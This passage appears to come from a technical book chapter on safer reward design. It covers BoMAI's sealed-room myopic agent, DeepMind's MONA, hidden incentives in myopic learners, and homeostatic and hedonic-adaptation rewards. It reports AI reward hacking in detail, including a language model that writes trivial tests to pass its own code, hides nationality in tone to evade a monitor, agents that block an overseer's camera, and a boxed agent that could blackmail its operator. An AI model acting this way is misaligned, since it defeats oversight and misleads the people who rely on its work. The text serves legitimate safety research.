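Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, avoid this estimate by tying the end of the window to the opening of a door. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has no connection to the outside. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gives a reward of 0. If nobody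 presses the button, a time limit ends the episode.

The argument that this agent won't seek power outside the room has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to raise the reward of the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and the episode is over by then.
3. All the rewards for the episode have already arrived at that point.
4. So no change in the outside world can raise the total that the agent maximises.

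Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the agent expects feedback of 0.7 at each. If, after step 5, it persuades the operator to go out and run an errand for it, it gives up the remaining 15 steps, an expected total of 10.5, and gains nothing. A plan to take over the world would bring the agent the same feedback as the errand, however likely the plan was to succeed.

This only works if the room is well sealed. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They think a large company could afford it.

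Inside the room, the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser with a fixed-end window, so it still has a reason to gain whatever power it can there. It earns the most reward by giving answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell good answers from bad. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can find a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask the agent for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

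Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

But the agent's indifference to the outside world is also a flaw, as it is for the robot that floods the floor. If an answer earns 3 points in the room and causes 10 points' worth of damage when people act on it, the agent has no reason to withhold it. The harm would be accidental, because the agent doesn't seek it, but the operators must still find the fault before they do something irreversible.

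### What if the reward is what the computer stores?

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. Once the operator has typed a reward, it is stored in the computer's memory as a number that somebody could later change. The agent might therefore entertain two hypotheses, one that its reward is what the operator gives and another that its reward is what the computer ends up storing. Both fit everything the agent has observed, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

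An agent that accepts the stored-reward hypothesis has a reason to influence the outside world after all. It could trick the operator into starting some process that later reaches the computer and raises the recorded rewards. This repeats the problem of the box and the camera, with the memory in place of the camera. Cohen and colleagues warn more generally that even when a diagram correctly shows that an agent's actions can't affect its rewards, the agent acts on its own model of the world, which may differ from the diagram.

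Their remedy is to make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. During an episode, the program can use only a limited memory of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited memory, but it can't output any rewards then. The agent's initial confidence in a program is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1, together with a factor that doesn't depend on ℓ. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a program 1,024 times less likely at the start. If β is 0.1, they make it ten billion times less likely.

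A program that treats the reward as what the operator types can ignore the outside world while the door is shut, because nothing outside affects what happens in the room. Between episodes, when the memory limit does not apply, it can work out what has changed outside. A program that treats the reward as depending on later events outside must output the reward before the episode ends, so it has to work out those events in advance, within the memory limit. It should therefore need more memory cells.

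Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that ties the rewards to outside effects of the agent's actions uses more episode memory than the true one. Given this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually settles on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the assumption is slight. For each of ten control tasks on a public leaderboard, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The widest layer had 8 to 20 units in tasks with two or three state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in two tasks with 24 variables. This fits the idea that larger environments need more memory. But the last two tasks have the same number of variables, so something other than the size of the environment quadrupled the width.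 The width of a network that controls a simulated walker is also a very indirect measure of the memory of a program that predicts the world. They suggest a more direct test, which would compare one environment with another that contains it.

The proof also concerns only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, especially if people demonstrated this to it. It would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

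A second set of results covers whether BoMAI is useful. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns from them. The agent calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the probability of these calls falls to zero. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true description of the world and the mentor's true policy are both among the hypotheses the agent considers.

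The memory penalty may slow this learning. The true hypothesis also uses episode memory, so a severe penalty lowers the agent's initial confidence in it. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how often the agent needs its mentor, and this limit rises as that initial confidence falls.

No one could run BoMAI, since it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues present it as a design whose features a practical system might borrow. One is a window that closes before the agent's effects on the outside world can change its reward. Another is a memory penalty that favours hypotheses consistent with this. Only the first carries over easily, because a trained neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses for a designer to penalise.

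### Foresight from an overseer

BoMAI plans over a whole episode, and a sealed room limits what its plans can affect. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, does not need a sealed room. It shortens the window to one step and gets foresight from an *overseer*, a person or another AI system that judges each action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase the expected value of

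r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + ... + γ^(T−t) r(T)

where r is the feedback at each step and T is the last step. MONA adjusts it to increase only

r(t) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues train a neural network this way by cutting each recorded run into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the feedback, and applying the usual policy gradient update.

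Approval can correct the flaw of a short window. An overseer who knows that water ruins floorboards could give flooding an approval of −10, bringing the total to −7, and training would make flooding less likely. The robot still learns to flood if the overseer doesn't know about the damage.

Approval also blocks hacks that need several steps, even if the overseer can't recognise them. One example is the robot that drags a white sheet over a dusty floor. Ordinary training credits the dragging with the points the robot later collects from the sheet. Under MONA, the dragging earns no feedback when it happens, and its only other source of credit is the overseer's opinion of it. An overseer who thinks the dragging is pointless won't approve of it, even without suspecting a trick.

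For this reason, the approval must not depend on what happens next. If the overseer waited to see the result and approved of whatever had led to high feedback, the later points would again count as credit for the dragging. Farquhar and colleagues express this with the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for tampering. Under MONA, the diagram has no chain from an action through later states to the quantity that training increases. There is still a chain through the approval of the action itself, so the agent may gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

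Two theorems describe how good the resulting policy can be. MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the return that policy would go on to collect. If the approval instead equals the return that some expert would go on to collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because, unlike pure imitation, it may improve on the expert's action at each step.

In both theorems, success is measured by the feedback as the designer wrote it. An overseer who perfectly predicted flawed feedback would therefore approve the first step of a hack, and MONA would learn the hack. MONA is safer only if the overseer's approval reflects what people want rather than what the scoring rule will reward.

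### Tests that make the code easy

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, each with a hack that takes more than one step. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then a program. A second language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Gemini then received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

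Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already good at such problems and they wanted to leave room for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model explored.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write one trivial test and repeat it ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The model's observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

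The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for the same steps, but the tests it wrote in the first step got no credit for success in the second. It earned a lower observed reward but did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern across ten random seeds for each method. They also confirmed that the models in both conditions tried the trick during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

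The comparison shows how MONA differs from *process supervision*, which rewards individual steps of a task instead of only its outcome. Ordinary training also used step-by-step rewards, but the model still learned the hack because the later reward also reinforced the earlier step.

### Nationality hidden in the tone

In the second environment, the same model handled invented loan applications. In the first step it summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. In the second step it saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan. It earned 1 if its decision matched the recorded one and −1 if it didn't.

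Farquhar and colleagues constructed the records so that the decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, and matched whether income exceeded expenses 70 per cent of the time. A model that used only income and expenses could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used nationality could reach 1.

Under ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 even though its summaries almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to income, and stressed that an English applicant had very little money to spare. To check that nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. The MONA model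 had reached roughly the best result possible without the forbidden information.

One run suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide what it was doing. In that run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model received a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried. The result shows that training can produce a hidden code, but it does not show that penalties for openness are the cause.

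The loan task also tested approval based on outcomes. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the result was used as approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy took nationality into account without any sign of doing so. Training was still myopic, but the hack returned because the approval now included the later outcome.

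Prediction can also reintroduce the hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders who noticed the hidden code would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

### A camera behind a box

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. It is meant to deliver one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. But if the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can deliver both. The second box is worth as much as a hundred steps of penalty, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that maximises reward over the whole episode should block the camera whenever it can deliver both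 boxes.

Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the window freely. They computed approval from a policy that behaves as intended and added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. With perfect approval, a one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole, while agents with longer windows learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer window to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking over an intermediate range of window lengths.

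In a variant with four boxes that only partly blocked the view, the agent needed one, two or three of them to hide the hole. When the hack required more boxes, the agent learned it only with a longer window. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues also started some agents with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore removed the hack from agents that already used it, as well as steering agents away from discovering it.

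Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, produced no usable result. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried many forms of collusion, including hints in their messages and codes in the size of their bids, but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the environment couldn't test whether MONA prevents this hack.

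The evidence for MONA comes from two tasks of two steps each, with one fairly small language model, and from a toy grid. In all three, the experimenters knew the hack in advance and built the task around it. The results show that removing credit for later feedback has the predicted effect, but not how well overseers could judge single steps in a task with hundreds.

### What MONA can't stop and what it costs

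Like any short window, MONA does not prevent a hack that an agent completes in one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each expected test and prints its answer. A chatbot that flatters its user also earns its reward immediately. MONA would stop the cleaning robot from parking in front of a clean tile only if the overseer's disapproval outweighed the point the robot earned by parking there.

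The designer chooses what counts as one step. In Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment. If the model had written its tests and its program in a single reply, with one reward for both, the trivial tests would have been part of a one-step hack and MONA would have reinforced them. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one accurately and an agent can't do unacceptable damage within one. Smaller steps require the overseer to make more judgements.

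MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks. An overseer might approve the first move for some other reason. For instance, the overseer might think the robot is spreading the sheet to protect the floor, and the robot could then be one step away from an easy reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks. A model may also have goals from earlier training that lead it to plan ahead. MONA doesn't reward such plans, but it may not remove them.

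The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert observers first took for a blunder. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In Go, nothing would offset this loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the feedback is flawed, though, a baffling move that earns a high return could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

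A designer can compromise by training on the next M steps of feedback plus approval for the state that follows. Larger values of M usually allow both better performance and longer hacks. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for systems whose hacks people could no longer expect to detect, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

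### Myopic learners that look further ahead

BoMAI and MONA both depend on the agent actually being myopic, and a designer can't establish this just by reading the learning rule. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), whose title refers to a learner changing the situations it will later face. They set the discount factor to zero, which in effect made each step its own episode, but some learners still came to act for the sake of later steps.

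The basic test for myopia offers a choice like the one in the prisoner's dilemma. One action gives more feedback now, while the other gives less now but improves the feedback at the next step. A truly myopic learner should always take the first action, even though the second would give it more feedback in the long run.

The learners sometimes failed this test when Krueger and colleagues added an outer process called *population-based training*, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Suppose investing lowers the present feedback by 1 and raises the next by 3, and the outer process compares learners every ten steps. A learner that never invests scores 0. A learner that always invests scores −10 + 27 = 17, because the benefit of the last investment comes too late to count. The learning rule inside each learner pushes it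 to stop investing, but the outer process keeps copying the ones that invest. If the outer process is strong enough, the population ends up investing, even though each learner has a discount factor of zero.

*Q-learning*, which estimates the return of each action from experience, also sometimes failed the test without any outer process. One way this can happen is that the learner confuses the effect of an action with the effect of the situation in which it usually takes that action. A learner that has been investing for some time receives −1 + 3 = 2 at each step. If it doesn't link the 3 to its previous action, it may credit the present one. It then compares this 2 with the 0 it received during a period without investing, and keeps investing. Pardo and colleagues' learners without a clock made a similar mistake when they averaged over situations they couldn't distinguish.

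Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a content recommender. Strong outer-loop learners improved their scores partly by changing the users they would later serve. A recommender can do well by predicting what people will click on or by making people more predictable, and its designer may want only the first.

The remedy was to keep moving the learners between several copies of the environment. When a learner invests, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so investing no longer improves its own score. With this change, both kinds of learner passed the test. The remedy requires several environments similar enough to swap learners between, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than for a service with one set of users.

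To check that a system is myopic, then, a developer has to examine both the rule that updates it and every process that chooses between versions of it. These processes include tuning the settings, deciding which saved version to keep, and retraining on data that an earlier version influenced. In the programming task, the hacking models earned the highest observed reward, so a developer who trained many models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total would favour any that had learned to hack. This selection would restore some of the incentive that the training rule had removed.

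The same applies to a practical imitation of BoMAI. Even if its updates counted reward only within the episode, its makers would be selecting for effects outside the room if they kept the versions whose advice led to the most business afterwards. BoMAI itself avoids this because its designers specify how it chooses and leave nothing for later selection to change.

Developers can also test behaviour directly, as Krueger and colleagues did, by offering the agent a loss now that it would accept only if it valued later feedback. An agent that accepts the loss fails the test, whatever its discount factor. A pass applies only to that choice and that training history, and an agent that understood the purpose of the test could refuse the loss in order to pass.

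## Rewards that satiate or adapt

A short window removes the incentive for slow schemes but not for quick ones. A designer can instead try to limit how much feedback any scheme can bring in, and could borrow two ways of doing this from animals. Food is less rewarding to a rat once it is full, so a designer could give feedback only for relieving a need. People also get used to good fortune, so a designer could score each moment against what the agent has come to expect.

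### Feedback for relieving a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's drive theory into a reward function. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as its temperature and glucose level. Each quantity has a *set point*, which is its ideal value. The *drive*, D, is the distance between the internal state and the set points, so it is 0 when every quantity is at its ideal value. The feedback for a step is the fall in drive:

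r = D(before) − D(after)

A meal gives a hungry animal positive feedback. Eating past the set point gives negative feedback, because the drive rises again.

Suppose the cleaning robot's only need is charge, and its drive is the number of units missing from its battery. Each step of work uses one unit, and one step in the dock fills the battery. The robot starts four units short and has five steps.

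| Plan | Units missing after each step | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock first, then work | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Work first, then dock | 5, 6, 7, 8, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 8 | 4 |

Written out, the return over T steps is

(D0 − D1) + (D1 − D2) + ... + (D(T−1) − DT) = D0 − DT

In the sum, each drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. This leaves the starting drive, D0, minus the final drive. Since the drive can't fall below 0, no plan can return more than D0, which is 4 for the robot, however long the window.

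Because of this cancellation, the plain sum depends only on the robot's charge when the window closes, so the robot has no incentive to avoid running low before then. If docking also reduces its reward, a robot with a sliding window may put off docking at every step, like Lattimore and Hutter's postponing agent.

Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting corrects this. Over an endless run, the return becomes

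D0 − (1 − γ)(D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + ...)

When future rewards are discounted, every step with an unmet need lowers the return, so the policy that maximises reward also minimises the discounted deviations from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk between two fixed points on a hillside, where height stands for drive. Descending earns points and climbing loses them. Without discounting, every route scores the same. If early steps count for more, the best route goes straight down, stays at the bottom as long as possible and climbs back at the end. They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

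A finite window weakens the correction because the final drive keeps extra weight. The robot in the table still gets a higher discounted return by docking last when γ = 0.9 (1.8 against 0.9), but does better by docking first when γ = 0.5 (3.1 against −1.4).

An agent with this kind of reward can learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received alcohol injections after a distinctive cue. Their body temperature fell on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the pattern with a simulated agent, which learned to warm itself after the cue because this kept its temperature closer to the set point.

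The feedback also depends on an estimate of how much an outcome will reduce the drive. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals make this estimate partly from taste, and that errors in it could explain why they overeat food rich in salt, sugar or fat. Like any other reward, a satiating reward can therefore mislead an agent that can get the taste without the nourishment.

### Why a cap might make an agent safer

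With ordinary feedback, an agent that takes control of the signal gains something at every remaining step, so a longer window makes tampering more attractive. With undiscounted homeostatic reward, tampering can gain the agent at most the drive that would otherwise remain at the end. If the robot would finish two units short without tampering, breaking into the battery gauge gains it at most 2 points, however long the window is. Capping the feedback at each step would not stop the gain from growing with the window, because 1 point per step adds up to 10,000 over 10,000 steps.

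*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on how brains regulate motivation, argues more broadly for objectives that an agent can satisfy. If an agent can easily reach a bounded objective, it has much less reason to seek power to do so. The essay adds that designers must first find a way to specify such objectives robustly and keep them stable. Even then, an agent that maximises a capped return would take extreme measures to make its success slightly more certain, unless those measures had some downside for it.

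Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, likewise argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The paper presents eight main test environments, all small grids. In one, the agent loses points if its food level is too low or too high, so an agent that eats as much as it can will fail. Another adds a need for water, and a third adds gold coins, which the agent can collect without limit.

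Pihlakas wants agents to balance goals such as eating and drinking, since drinking doesn't make up for a lack of food. Calculating an agent's drive by squaring each deficit and adding the squares has this effect. An agent that is 4 units short of food but has enough water has a drive of 16, while one that is 2 units short of each has a drive of only 8. Reducing a deficit from 4 to 3 lowers the drive by 7, but reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1, so the agent gains most by reducing its largest deficit. Unlimited goals such as collecting gold need a separate rule, because enough coins could outweigh any fixed penalty for hunger. Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for these goals, and penalties that grow steeply as the agent moves further from a safe range.

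These environments penalise the agent for being outside the range, whereas Keramati and Gutkin score the change in drive. If the penalty applies at every step, it accumulates, so an agent that is always hungry has more to gain from falsifying its food level when its window is longer. Pihlakas expects the scoring to make specification gaming impossible in the benchmarks, but no scoring rule can by itself protect the readings it relies on.

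*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* also treats animal needs as evidence that an outside system can redirect a trained agent without retraining it. In an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, animals that had always disliked salt water sought it out the first time they were short of salt. The essay suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds the values together, weighting each by current needs.

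Suppose the robot reaches a junction with its dock on the left and a dirty room on the right. It has learned these values:

| Direction | Value for charge | Value for clean patches | Total with a full battery, weight 0.2 on charge | Total with a low battery, weight 1 on charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 5.2 | 6 |

The robot turns right with a full battery and left with a low one, without learning anything new in between. The totals are exact only if the robot then follows the same policy it used when learning the values, so its choice may not be the best possible. One commenter on the essay suggests instead that the animals in the salt experiment imagined drinking the salt water and how it would feel.

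According to the essay, people rarely resist these loops, but many would probably remove them if they could, to get pleasure without building up tolerance. An artificial agent that could alter its own needs might do something similar.

### An action that resets the needs

In the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer gave agents such an ability and tested whether a cap on the reward kept them working. The agents learned with PPO in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns close to 1 point for succeeding quickly and 0.1 for succeeding at the time limit.

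Metoyer added feedback for relieving three needs. A new view relieves the need to explore, picking up a key relieves the need to grasp, and opening a door relieves the need to open. Each need ranges from 0 to 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows slightly at each step. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. No episode can yield more relief than this, with or without discounting.

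Metoyer then changed an action that normally does nothing so that it resets all three needs to 0. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.75. The reset is a form of input tampering because it changes the needs that the scoring program reads. The cap still holds because the agent can't collect more relief until its needs have grown again.

The table shows in how many runs out of 20 the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes late in training. "Normalisation" is an optional part of PPO that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

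| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 | 0 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. In that setting, adding the satiation reward improved performance when agents had to earn it and reduced performance when they could supply it themselves.

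### Why the cap didn't help

An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.75, while one that presses reset once and then walks to the goal collects most of that plus the task reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, and in every layout some route to the goal returned more than 0.75. With the reset available, the best routes found used it once or twice and returned at least 1.46.

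The reset adds little to a good route, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve two of the needs anyway. In a simplified grid without the need to explore, using the reset raised the best possible return by only 0.012 when needs grew by 1/160 per step. An optimal agent would therefore tamper a little and still do its job, but the trained agents failed because PPO did not find the optimal policy. In the delusion box, by contrast, the optimal reward-maximising agent gains nothing more from doing its task.

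The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they had not become single-minded tamperers either. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, they pressed reset less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible relief but less than half the total return of the best routes.

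Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already yields too much reward. A random agent presses reset about once every seven steps. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, each need climbs to only about 0.04 between presses, so the agent collects nearly all the available relief without learning anything. Any further relief mainly teaches it when to press, and the frequent small rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

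The training records fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within about the first 27,000 of two million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before failing. Most seem to have found the goal by chance and learned nothing from it. Metoyer did not test the explanation directly, and changing the PPO setting that controls randomness might alter the result.

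The claim that solving the task is optimal is also limited, because Metoyer's check of the 200 layouts assumed full knowledge of the grid, whereas the agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. Metoyer made the check after the experiments had finished. The trials covered two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so they show that a capped reward can fail but not how often it would fail elsewhere.

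### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a fixed cost for every press. These runs used DoorKey with needs that grew by 1/160 per step and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Presses per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the typical agent pressed reset 27 times per episode, losing 0.27, much less than the 0.75 it could gain. With a penalty of 0.1, the same behaviour would have lost it 2.7. Random pressing was no longer worthwhile, and every agent learned the task, though more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at this penalty.

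The change happens at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in between. In the simplified grid, an optimal agent stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. To apply the penalty, the designer must be able to detect every press, and might then be able to disable the action altogether. The penalty would be more useful where the same action is sometimes legitimate.

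### Farming a need

An agent can also exploit a satiating reward without changing its needs directly. In DoorKey, it can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, relieving the need to grasp each time. Metoyer calls this *farming*. It resembles the cyclist riding in circles for shaping rewards, except that the reward for each repeated pick-up is limited to the drive that has built up since the last one.

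With normalisation on and no reset available, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming left these agents worse off, because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum while they kept the need to grasp low. Their total relief over an episode was less than −1.

When Metoyer turned normalisation off, no agent farmed the satiation reward. Another 20 agents received a fixed, uncapped bonus for every pick-up, and all of them farmed it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. So the cap does remove the gain from repeating an action, even if some learners still repeat it.

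In KeyCorridor, agents farmed the key early in training by picking it up repeatedly, but almost all had stopped by the end, and every run solved the task. Metoyer had expected the farming to persist. The experiments did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses, including this one and the hypothesis that needs which refill would speed up learning by adding urgency. Agents whose needs never refilled learned about as quickly, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding agents once for the key and once for the door.

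### Getting used to feedback

Satiation depends on how much an agent has had, while *hedonic adaptation* depends on how much it has come to expect. People who win a lottery or suffer a serious accident tend to return towards their earlier level of happiness, a pattern psychologists call the hedonic treadmill.

Suppose a robot's reward at each step is the feedback minus the feedback it expected, and its expectation then moves a tenth of the way towards the actual feedback. The robot has been receiving feedback of 1 per step and expects 1. If it breaks into the scoring program and sets the feedback to 10, its reward is 9 at the first step, 8.1 at the second and 7.29 at the third. Its total reward approaches but never exceeds 90, whereas an agent whose reward was the feedback itself would gain an extra 9 at every step.

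This cap has the same source as the homeostatic one. Each surprise changes the expectation by a tenth of its size, so the surprises sum to ten times the overall change in expectation. The robot gains nothing by letting the feedback fall and raising it again, because the negative surprises cancel the positive ones. However, steady honest work now earns nothing either, and the robot has a new reason to tamper with its expectation, because resetting it to 1 would let the robot collect the 90 points again.

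In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike define happiness in a similar way but include expectations about the future:

happiness = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the feedback just received, and V is the agent's own estimate of the feedback still to come. Reinforcement learning programs already compute this number, the *temporal-difference error*, to correct their estimates. Suppose the robot expects 5 more points this morning. It cleans a patch and earns 1 point, then finds the study door shut and expects only 3 more. Without discounting, its happiness is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. By this definition, the robot is unhappy despite receiving positive feedback, because its estimate of future points fell by 2 and it earned only 1.

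Daswani and Leike make no claim about whether an agent experiences any of this. They separate happiness from reward partly because adding a positive constant to every reward in an endless discounted run does not change the task, but would make an agent happier if its happiness were its reward. Under their definition, the extra happiness disappears once the agent has adjusted its estimates.

They also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Its estimate of future reward is by definition the average of what follows, so outcomes above and below the estimate cancel out. An agent can be unhappy on average if it has learned what the best policy would earn but keeps following a worse one.

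The definition fits people's reports of happiness about as well as simpler ones do. Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone game in which more than 18,000 people chose between certain and risky rewards and rated their happiness. On average, their measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, and one based on accumulated reward had a correlation of 0.59. They call the comparison inconclusive, partly because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two measures gave similar predictions.

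### An agent that maximises its own happiness

Consider an agent that tries to maximise the sum of its happiness over a fixed-end window. If its estimates follow a fixed rule and equal 0 when the window closes, then without discounting the sum is

total happiness = G − V(start)

where G is the ordinary return. The starting estimate is the same whatever the agent does next, so it should act exactly as a reward maximiser would.

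The result changes if the agent can choose its estimates. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent could make itself permanently happy by always being pessimistic. Suppose feedback r ranges from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so the worst possible future is worth −10. If the agent fixes its estimate at −20 in every situation, its happiness at each step is r − 18 + 20, or r + 2, which is never below 1. The agent would also have no basis for choosing between actions, because its estimates would no longer distinguish good situations from bad ones.

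Pessimism can also prevent happiness. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is for 0, or accept a loss of 1 to reach a place that pays 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never leaves, and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent is unhappy for one step, then happy until its estimates match the rewards it receives. Daswani and Leike conclude that it makes more sense to hold the learning algorithm fixed and ask which environments would make the agent happy.

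### Comparison as a spur to exploration

If adaptation leaves people less satisfied, it is unclear why they should have it. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, propose that it helps them learn. They gave simulated agents an internal reward with up to three weighted parts:

f = w1 r + w2 (r − Q) + w3 (r − ρ)

The first part is the task reward r. The second compares r with Q, the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of its action, and so adapts with experience. The third compares r with a fixed *aspiration level*, ρ. As in Sorg and colleagues' experiments with the simulated bird, the designers searched for the internal reward that produced the most task reward.

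The agents looked for food in a seven-by-seven grid and earned 1 point for each step they spent on the food square. In one version, the food stayed in place for 2,500 steps. In another, it moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime.

| Internal reward | Average task reward, fixed food | Average task reward, moving food |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
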